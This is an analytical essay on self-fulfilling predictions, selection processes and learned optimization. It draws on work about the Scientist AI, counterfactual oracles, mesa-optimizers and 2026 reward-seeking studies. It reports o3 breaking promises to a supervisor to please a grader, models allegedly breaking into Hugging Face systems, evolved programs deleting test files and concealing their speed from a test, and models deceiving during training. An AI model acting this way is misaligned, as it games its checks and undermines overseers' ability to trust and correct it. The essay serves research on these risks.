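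Lukas Finnveden found a more important difference in how he and Maxwell assumed the system was trained. Maxwell was thinking of a system that learns from a fixed set of past situations and outcomes. Its answers can't change those outcomes, so training can't reward it for making its answers come true. Finnveden was thinking of a system that makes a prediction, waits to see what happens and then adjusts itself. If an adjustment leads it to find self-fulfilling answers, it will make fewer errors, and training will tend to keep the adjustment. Its developers might believe they were training an ordinary predictor when they were using something closer to reinforcement learning. Maxwell accepted that this kind of training would lead the system to fixed points.

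Demski argued that a search can happen even if no single part of a system carries it out. For example, someone might often ask the machine what they will do next, and tend to do whatever it says. Their behaviour becomes more regular, the machine learns the pattern, and its predictions make the behaviour more regular still. Together, the person and the machine reach a fixed point that neither was searching for. If the machine learns to anticipate this process, it may skip to a later stage, so that part of the search takes place inside the machine.

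Vanessa Kosoy described a minimal example of self-fulfilling prediction. A machine predicts either A or B in each round. If it predicts A, A happens 99% of the time, and if it predicts B, B always happens. The machine assumes that its predictions don't affect the outcome. It estimates how often each outcome occurs and predicts each one that often. If it starts by predicting each outcome half the time, B happens in 50.5% of rounds, so the machine starts to predict B slightly more often, which makes B more common again. If it fully updated its estimate at each step, the share of A predictions would fall from 50% to 18% after 100 steps and to 0.3% after 500. Kosoy's machine learns more gradually, but its share of A predictions also falls toward zero.

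Nothing in this model compares A with B or represents a world full of Bs. Yet a difference of one percentage point in how reliably the predictions come true is enough to make one outcome disappear. This is the exchange's clearest example of a predictor without goals helping to steer the world. Whether the result is harmful depends on what B is.

Another commenter, Bunthut, showed that a predictor could behave as if it had a goal because it believed that it did. Suppose the predictor is a metal box on your desk, and it expects "the metal box on your desk" to choose whichever self-fulfilling prophecy leads to the most paperclips. You ask it how likely your digital records are to survive for 100 years. The answer depends on how well you look after them, which depends on what the box tells you. The predictor works out that such a box would give you a low number, so that you give up on digital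 records and buy paper, which needs paperclips. It therefore gives you the low number, which proves accurate because you neglect the records. Its belief about the box is also accurate, but only because it holds that belief.

Maxwell came to a similar conclusion in a follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*. A predictor that knows of something whose predictions always seem to come true may keep revising its forecast until it is consistent with those predictions coming true, even if it doesn't realize that the predictions are its own. This considerably weakens his earlier reassurance, because a lack of self-awareness doesn't rule out a search for fixed points.

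### Answers that nobody reads

The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a way to remove the reward for influence. His counterfactual oracle answers every question, but a random process occasionally hides the answer from everyone, perhaps one time in a hundred. Only the hidden answers count towards its training, so the oracle does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads the answer.

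In the earlier bank example, a forecast of p makes a run happen with probability 3p² − 2p³. If the chance of a run is 20% when no forecast appears, the oracle should answer 20%. But if someone publishes that figure, the chance falls to 10.4%, so the oracle's answer is accurate only if nobody hears it. Such an answer is still useful for many purposes. For example, a forecast of what an epidemic would do if nobody were warned can help a government decide how hard to try to prevent it.

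The method has practical drawbacks. Ninety-nine answers in a hundred contribute nothing to training, and users have to do without any answer that does. The method is also hard to use with several oracles at once. If one oracle's answer is hidden but another's isn't, the published answer could make the hidden one come true, and training could gradually favour oracles that helped one another in this way. The random process would therefore have to hide all the related answers together.

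For the Scientist AI, Fornasiere and colleagues drew on earlier work on oracles. In training, they would ask how likely an event would be if the predictor gave a particular answer, whether or not it would actually give that answer. For the bank, a good predictor would reply that announcing a 20% chance of a run leads to an actual chance of 10%, announcing 50% leads to 50%, and announcing 80% leads to 90%. These replies describe how depositors would react without recommending an announcement. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that ensuring accurate replies is an open problem. Each bank receives only one forecast, so nobody sees what would have happened after a different one.

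### The prediction as an intervention

Bengio and colleagues make this approach more precise by treating a released prediction as an action rather than as evidence about the world. The distinction matters because forecasters mostly predict runs at weak banks, so records would show runs following gloomy forecasts even if no depositor ever read one. The predictor has to work out what would happen if someone set the published number to 80% without changing the bank's accounts, which statisticians write as do(forecast = 80%). Bengio and colleagues require that such an intervention change the predictor's beliefs only about the future. To help the predictor learn the difference, they suggest that the training data include small experiments in which published predictions affect what happens.

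The ordinary software around the predictor then looks for a number q that satisfies

q = Q(run | do(forecast = q)).

Here Q is the predictor's estimate. The software looks for a forecast that equals this estimate after the effect of releasing the forecast is taken into account. If no such forecast exists, being careful about interventions can't create an accurate one, but the software can choose the forecast with the smallest gap between forecast and estimate. In the example where any forecast of 50% or more prevents the event, it would announce 50%, and the event wouldn't happen.

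If several numbers satisfy the equation, the software has to choose between them. Bengio and colleagues require it to use explicit criteria that people can audit. The predictor only estimates the reaction curve, and its training doesn't depend on which number the software picks. This avoids the drift in Kosoy's example, as long as the predictor has learned the reactions correctly. It would learn that B is slightly more reliable when predicted, but its training would not favor predicting B to gain that reliability.

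### Holding a random walk in place

The consequence invariance training rule is meant to stop the predictor from making the choice itself. An example from Bengio and colleagues shows how far the rule succeeds. A number moves up or down by one at each step, and any forecast between ¼ and ¾ makes itself accurate. If the predictor always announces ½, the number wanders, and after 10,000 steps it is typically around 100 steps from where it began.

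Now suppose the predictor announces ¾ whenever the number is below 5, ¼ whenever it is above 5, and ½ at 5. All these forecasts are accurate, but in the long run the number is within two steps of 5 about 93% of the time. If someone moves it to 50, it drifts back by an average of half a step per move and reaches 5 again after about 90 moves.

Consequence invariance rules this out by requiring mirror-image forecasts on either side of zero. If b(z) is the forecast minus ½ when the number is at z, then

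b(−z) = −b(z).

The predictor that holds the number near 5 breaks this rule at −3, where it pushes up just as it does at 3.

The same tactic centred on zero meets the requirement and keeps the number within two steps of zero 93% of the time. An invariant predictor can also pull positive numbers towards 5 and negative numbers towards −5. A number that starts at zero is then equally likely to reach either one first. If both 5 and −5 were disasters, the symmetry would not stop the predictor from causing one of them.

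More symmetry gives more protection. Bengio and colleagues also consider a number that moves around a circle, like the hand of a clock, after a random spin that makes every position equally likely. No position is central, so an invariant predictor can't favour any of them. They acknowledge that, in general, the strength of the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist and whether the predictor can express them, which they have not analysed.

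Few important events have the clock's symmetry. A bank's accounts, its history and the law, for example, all make either survival or failure more likely. Invariance covers a choice between two self-fulfilling forecasts only if they were equally probable to begin with and swapping them leaves everything else consistent. For most banks, then, invariance doesn't determine which accurate forecast the system should release.

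### Who writes the criteria

LawZero's two 2026 papers suggest different ways to choose. In March, Fornasiere and colleagues proposed choosing without regard to the consequences, such as by picking the least committal prediction about the future. For the bank with accurate forecasts of 0, 0.5 and 1, the software would presumably announce 0.5, and the bank would fail half the time. In July, Bengio and colleagues allowed the software to prefer the prediction with the lowest estimated risk of a specified harm. If the harm is a bank run, the software would announce 0 and the bank would survive.

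The July approach is better for the depositors, but it gives the system a goal in the strict sense, because the software represents one outcome as worse than another and chooses what to announce on that basis. Bengio and colleagues themselves describe the guardrail as deliberately sensitive to consequences. Even if the predictor has no goals, the system that depositors deal with has one, which comes from whoever wrote the criteria.

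A goal of this kind is easier to control than one hidden in a neural network. People can read it, argue about it and change it, and the software can use it only to choose among predictions that would come true. But there may be many of these. If 20 independent questions each have two self-fulfilling answers, the software can choose from about a million combinations, all of which would be accurate. A company could choose the combination that suited its investments and still have a perfect forecasting record. To detect this, auditors would need to see the predictions that the software released and the rejected ones that would also have come true.

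Withholding every dangerous prediction wouldn't avoid the choice. If depositors learn that the system gives no answer when a forecast might cause a run, they may treat the lack of an answer as a warning and withdraw their money. Bengio and colleagues assume that giving no answer is the cautious option, and say that cases where it is itself risky need separate analysis.

The criteria can also favor outcomes that are bad for people. Suppose a bank is already insolvent and loses more of its customers' money every month. A rule to minimize the chance of a run this month would select a reassuring forecast, which would come true and keep the bank open while the losses grew. The predictor might correctly forecast those losses too, but they wouldn't affect the choice unless somebody had included them in the rule.

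## Can a process without foresight be as dangerous as a planner?

A reassuring forecast can keep an insolvent bank open for months. A dishonest manager can do the same, but also forge the accounts before the auditors arrive and send money abroad in case the forgery fails. Depositors lose money either way, but only the manager prepares for future events. The table compares a planner like this manager with the four processes on the marks of goal-like danger.

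| | Narrow harmful outcome | Recovery after interference | New means | Anticipation of countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning agent | Yes. It can aim at one exact result | Yes. It can notice a setback and make a new plan | Yes. It can test ideas in its model first | Yes. It can act against a defence that doesn't exist yet |
| Natural selection | Yes. A drug favours resistance to that drug | Yes, while the drug is present and some resistant cells survive | Yes, if each step towards them helps | No. A colony can only be lucky |
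| Market competition | Partly. Harm is usually a side effect of cutting costs or raising prices | Yes. Rivals take over the customers of a firm that closes | Yes. Firms invent things and copy one another | Only through its members. A firm can lobby against a law before it passes |
| Selection among predictors | Partly. Harmful errors build up if each one attracts customers | Yes, if customers go on rewarding the same forecasts | Few. A predictor can change only its numbers | No, unless a surviving predictor can plan |
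| Self-fulfilling prediction | Yes. It can ruin one particular bank | Partly. Forecasts return to a stable fixed point after a small push, but perhaps not after a large one | No. The announcement is the only means | No. Nothing in it represents a defence |

Markets are the most like a planner, but their foresight comes from the people and software in them. The other three processes have no foresight unless a surviving predictor can plan.

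### What lack of foresight costs

Selection removes variants that do badly now, even if they are halfway to something that would do very well. Suppose bacteria need two mutations to survive a drug, and either one alone kills the cell. A dish holds a billion cells, and each mutation occurs in one division in 100 million. Both occur together in one division in 10^16, so a resistant cell would take about 10 million generations to appear, or about 570 years at half an hour per generation.

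If the first mutation reduces a cell's descendants by only 10%, about 100 cells carry it at any time, and the wait falls to about 57 years. If the first mutation doubles the number of descendants, its carriers fill the dish in under 30 generations. The second mutation then appears almost at once, and if it also doubles the number of descendants, the whole process takes little more than a day.

Doctors exploit natural selection's lack of foresight when they treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once, since a bacterium that resists only one of them gains little. The same tactic would not stop a burglar who needs two keys, because they can plan ahead and steal one key months before it is useful.

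A planner can also hide its preparations on purpose, which selection cannot do. And a population adapts to a defence only after some of its members have been exposed to it, so a new drug works for a while. A planner that expects the drug may try to stop people from making it.

These limits don't rule out extreme results. A commenter on *Physics of RL*, a post about how training selects among ways of thinking, describes a system that happens to tamper with its own reward a little. Training reinforces the tampering, so the system does it more, until it reliably sets its reward very high and stops anyone from changing it. This could happen without foresight, but each stage has to occur and be rewarded before the next can spread, so people get chances to notice the early stages, which a planner could skip or disguise. Those chances help little if the early stages look harmless or pass too quickly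 for anyone to intervene.

### How much selection can do in a round

Under the replicator rule, if no variant leaves more than B times the average number of copies, no variant's share can grow by more than a factor of B in a round. On Yudkowsky's measure, copying therefore contributes at most

log₂ B bits per round.

In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, the outer loop replaced the worst fifth of learners with copies of the best fifth. Each of the best learners then had two copies on average, so each round contributed at most one bit of selection. A company that keeps the best of 20 versions of a product gets at most 4.3 bits. A variant needs about 19 bits to go from one in a million to half the population.

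Many traits come in degrees, and the Price equation gives a separate limit for these. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* derives the full equation for a language model as

change in average trait = Cov(ω, s) + average of (ω × Δs).

Here s is how much of the trait an answer has, and ω is the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Δs is any change in the same answer's trait score. For a trait that is visible in the text, Δs is zero, because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model writes it, so only the covariance term remains. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so the average moves slowly if answers hardly differ in the trait or if training barely changes their probabilities.

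Stricter selection brings diminishing returns. If a trait has a bell-shaped distribution and offspring inherit it fully, breeding from the best half raises the average by 0.8 standard deviations. Breeding from the best 1% raises it by 2.7, and breeding from the best one in a million, which is 10,000 times as selective, raises it by 5.0, less than twice as much. If offspring inherit only a quarter of their parents' advantage, as can happen when much of it is luck, all these gains fall by three-quarters.

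Both limits assume that selection can act only on variants that already exist. Mixing the traits of different parents helps supply new ones, as the physicist David MacKay worked out in a 2003 textbook. If each creature in a population has 10,000 switches, and each switch has an even chance of being set correctly, the number of correct settings averages 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. Breeding from the best half raises the average to about 5,040. If offspring are exact copies, progress soon stops, because the best of 1,000 creatures has only about 5,160 correct settings. If offspring instead take each switch at random from one of two parents, the variation returns and later rounds can add similar amounts. In a very large population, nearly all the switches are correct after about 200 rounds. AI developers already combine ideas from many competing systems, so limits based on bacteria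 that copy themselves may underestimate how quickly AI could change.

A bias that is already common can quickly become dominant. *Trait Hitchhiking* describes a small language model trained on multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a hint from the user. The researchers rewarded only correct answers, but in some runs the hints were right at least half the time. After 100 updates and 1,600 questions, the models from those runs followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test.

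### What it gains

The limits apply to each round, and rounds can be very short. A dog breeder who breeds from the best fifth of each litter and waits two years between generations needs about 17 years to accumulate 20 bits. Bacteria with a twofold advantage accumulate 20 bits in about ten hours. Software that copied the best of 20 versions every minute could accumulate that many in five minutes.

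Failures also do little to hinder the process. A burglar who sets off the alarm may go to prison and never try again, but a billion bacteria can die without affecting how the survivors mutate. If copies are easy to make, trial and error can therefore find solutions that nobody could have worked out in advance.

No part of a process needs to understand the whole for the process to be dangerous. In *Optimisation*, Douglas asks whether perfect lie detection for AI would solve the problem of cooperation. It would expose the bank manager, but it wouldn't catch a forecasting service that was sincerely too optimistic, or the customers who chose it.

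Such a process may also have no single part to switch off, as Critch argued about processes that reach the same result whoever carries them out. Douglas thinks political extremists often correctly notice that a system works against them, but then assume that somebody designed it to, so they look for a group that could decide to stop it when there may be none.

Selection has a different weakness because it depends on the conditions that reward a trait. When hospitals stop using a drug, resistance to it often declines, whereas a planner who loses one route to a goal will look for another. Changing the conditions may therefore be an easier way to stop selection than catching every variant, though perhaps not if the reward is an entire industry's profit.

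### Solutions that nobody expected

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) collects researchers' accounts of evolution inside computers. In one account, Karl Sims selected simulated creatures for speed, expecting them to evolve to walk or crawl. Some evolved into tall, rigid towers that briefly moved very fast by falling over. In another, programs competed at a version of noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. One program evolved to play extremely distant squares, and it won because its opponents ran out of memory trying to represent such a large board and crashed.

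Selection also produced programs that got around their tests. Researchers scored evolving programs by comparing their output with files of correct answers. One program deleted the files, and the test gave it a perfect score because there was nothing left to compare its output with.

The case closest to deception comes from Charles Ofria, who studied small self-copying programs in a virtual world. He wanted to prevent them from evolving to copy themselves faster, so his software measured each mutant's speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent. Speeds held steady for a while and then began to rise. The programs had evolved to respond to the test environment's inputs by not copying themselves at all, so they survived the test and then copied quickly elsewhere.

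Ofria made the test inputs resemble the normal ones. The programs then evolved to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that skipped them half the time had an even chance of looking slow in the test. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking each lineage in the main environment and deleting any program that became faster than its ancestors.

None of these programs represented Ofria, the test or a future without the test. The test removed only the fast programs it could detect. It is therefore much less reassuring that selection hides nothing on purpose, because unintended concealment may work just as well against an inspector as deliberate concealment. But the concealment appeared only after many programs had failed the test, and it worked only against that test. A planner could have started hiding its speed before Ofria decided to measure it.

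Lehman and colleagues chose these stories because they were surprising, so the stories don't show how often such things happen. Most of the tricks also needed only one unusual act, or a series of small changes that each helped. The stories are good evidence that selection finds unforeseen methods, but not that it can carry out a long plan whose early steps bring no benefit.

### When selection produces a planner

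Someone who thinks danger needs goals can accept all this and point out that humans, evolution's most dangerous product, have goals. People have driven other species extinct within a few thousand years by planning hunts, clearing forests and building ships. Selection has no goals itself, but if it is most dangerous when it produces planners, goals still matter a great deal.

Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk and colleagues asked in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) when machine learning would produce such a system. They call it a mesa-optimizer, a trained model that itself searches possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents. That objective may differ from the one used in training, just as people want many things other than descendants.

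"Risks from Learned Optimization" argues that training is more likely to produce a mesa-optimizer, a learned model that itself runs a search, if the tasks are varied, since a general method of search can work where a memorized answer would not. It is also more likely if training favours simple or compact models, because one search procedure can replace a long list of rules. The model must have enough computing power and memory to search, and training must be able to reach such a model by small improvements. Penalizing slow answers makes a mesa-optimizer less likely. Tasks that involve predicting people may also teach a model to represent planning, since people plan.

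Their argument about variety has a simple mathematical form. Suppose training can put a total effort P into finding good behaviour for N kinds of task. It can spend all of this on the tasks directly, or spend f(x) of it finding a model that adds x of its own effort to every task. The effort behind each task is then

(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Suppose P, the total to be divided, is 100, and producing a model whose search adds x to each task uses f(x) = x². With one kind of task, the best x is only 0.5, so a model that searches is hardly worth producing. With ten kinds, direct training puts 10 into each. Using 25 to produce a model with x = 5 leaves 7.5 for each task, and the model's search raises that to 12.5. With 20 kinds, the best choice is to use all 100 on the model's ability to search. Real training doesn't divide up a fixed total like this, but the calculation shows why variety might favour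 general search.

A mesa-optimizer would not necessarily deceive anyone. Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions for a model to behave well in training so that it can pursue something else later. It must care about what happens after the current training step, understand that training selects and changes models according to an objective, and expect the risk of being changed to end eventually. A model that met these conditions could anticipate countermeasures, even though the training process that produced it couldn't.

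### Reward-seeking in 2026

The best evidence that training can produce something like this concerns reward-seeking, which means working out what a grader will reward and acting on it. An AI can earn unintended rewards without reward-seeking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a well-known AI that learned to steer a racing boat in circles because this scored points, though it had no concept of a grader. A reward-seeking model that could cheat on a programming task may do the work honestly if it expects a grader to catch it.

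Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for reward-seeking by changing what a model believed. They trained two copies of the model on invented memos, articles and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of programming and users or OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. There were about 4,600 documents on each party's preferences. A reward-seeker should adopt the style the grader prefers, while a model that follows its users should adopt the style they prefer.

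The documents had to give the parties conflicting preferences, because in early trials, models that learned only one party's preference often assumed that the others shared it. A model's adopting that preference therefore didn't show which party it was trying to please. To check the final method, the researchers trained three models to please different parties, and on short programming tasks the method correctly identified whom each model was trying to please.

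They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows the share of runs in which the model broke this promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
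|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the belief roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version of o3 and multiplied them by about 68 in the late version. By the standard that psychologists apply to rats in mazes, the late version was choosing its actions based on grader approval. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, says the method doesn't distinguish whether approval may have been the model's final goal or a means to another.

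A goal of this kind can lead to acts that training never rewarded. Meinke, who worked on the study, cites an incident in which models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. He argues that nobody had rewarded them for break-ins and that they were pursuing high scores by new means. If he is right, the models were doing more than repeating previously rewarded habits.

The result may not hold for all models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), the LessWrong user vigji tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, including their training, so this doesn't refute the finding about o3. But it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

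*Physics of RL* offers one possible explanation. In its simplified model, a system can approach a task either by thinking about the grader or by using a skill specific to that task. Each approach improves with use, and training favours whichever gets more reward. With a single task, training favours thinking about the grader only if that approach starts out better or improves faster. With many tasks, practice at thinking about the grader on one task can carry over to others, so training may favour it even if it was very rare at first.

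Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organizations, introduces a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same computing power, favours strategies that work across many settings, such as reward-seeking. This prediction agrees with Hubinger and colleagues' argument but depends on how well each strategy transfers. A commenter on *Physics of RL* points out that thinking about the grader may add little if the system still needs every specific skill.

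### Would predictors learn the same thing?

During reinforcement learning, o3 produced answers, and training made it more likely to give the kinds of answers a grader rated highly. This could reward o3 for learning what graders like. The Scientist AI's predictor would instead learn from fixed data, which its answers can't change.

Training on fixed data can still reward a predictor for pleasing people. If human judges labelled the data, the predictor might learn what they would say instead of what is true. Bengio and colleagues try to prevent this by rewriting most sources as somebody's claims and recording only things such as direct measurements and proven statements as plain facts. The predictor can then learn that a judge tends to make a certain mistake without repeating it. They specify what this rewriting has to achieve but don't provide a finished method.

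*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Koller, 2026) supports the distinction between the two kinds of training, though only by analogy. It proves that rewarding a model for correct results allows the language in its written reasoning to drift without limit, whereas training it to imitate examples does not. This is because examples constrain every word, while rewarding only the result leaves the model free to reach it in strange ways. However, strange language is not a goal, and the proof concerns language models, not the Scientist AI.

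Some of the conditions for learned search are present. A predictor that answers questions about everything faces extremely varied tasks and has to model people who plan. The design also includes a component called the Explainer, which proposes statements that might help to answer a question, such as the steps of a proof. But a predictor could become powerful at searching for useful explanations without searching for outputs that will change the world, and it could have no preference about what people do with its answers.

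Selection after release could give a predictor the missing preference, with customers acting as the grader. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the reasons for expecting reward-seeking also apply to a wider range of motives. For a predictor on the market, the closest equivalent to reward-seeking would be wanting to be the version that customers keep.

Customers' choices alone could hardly build such a motive from scratch. A company that releases five versions a year and keeps one gets at most 23 bits of information from these choices in a decade, while a program that models customers and plans how to win them could take thousands of bits to specify. But a capable predictor already models people who want things, so a small change might be enough to make it use that ability on its own behalf, though nobody knows how small. The limit also disappears if the company trains new versions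 directly on customers' reactions, since every reaction can then adjust the whole network.

### Telling a goal from a bias

Højmark and colleagues' method could help settle whether selection gives goal-free predictors goals or only biases. Researchers could apply it to predictors that survive many rounds of selection by simulated customers. They would train one copy of each survivor on invented documents describing customers who keep predictors that give high forecasts, and a second copy on documents describing customers who keep those that give low ones. Both sets of documents would also describe the developers as wanting accuracy.

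The questions would have to be about events that customers can't affect, such as whether certain shops survived a particular year long ago. Otherwise an honest predictor might change its answer because customers' optimism does help shops survive. If half of those shops survived and both copies give a 65% chance, selection has left a bias. If one copy gives 80% and the other 30%, the predictor is probably using its beliefs about customers to choose its answers. The documents might shift the answers by themselves, so the researchers would need to run the same test on predictors from before the selection began and on others copied at random.

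A negative result from small predictors would be weak evidence, since they may be unable to plan. Researchers would have to repeat the test with larger predictors, more rounds of selection and more varied customers. If the two copies still agreed under these conditions, which should favour learned search, that would be good evidence that selection leaves only biases. If they began to disagree as the customers became more varied, the predictors would be acquiring goals for much the same reason that o3 may have acquired them.
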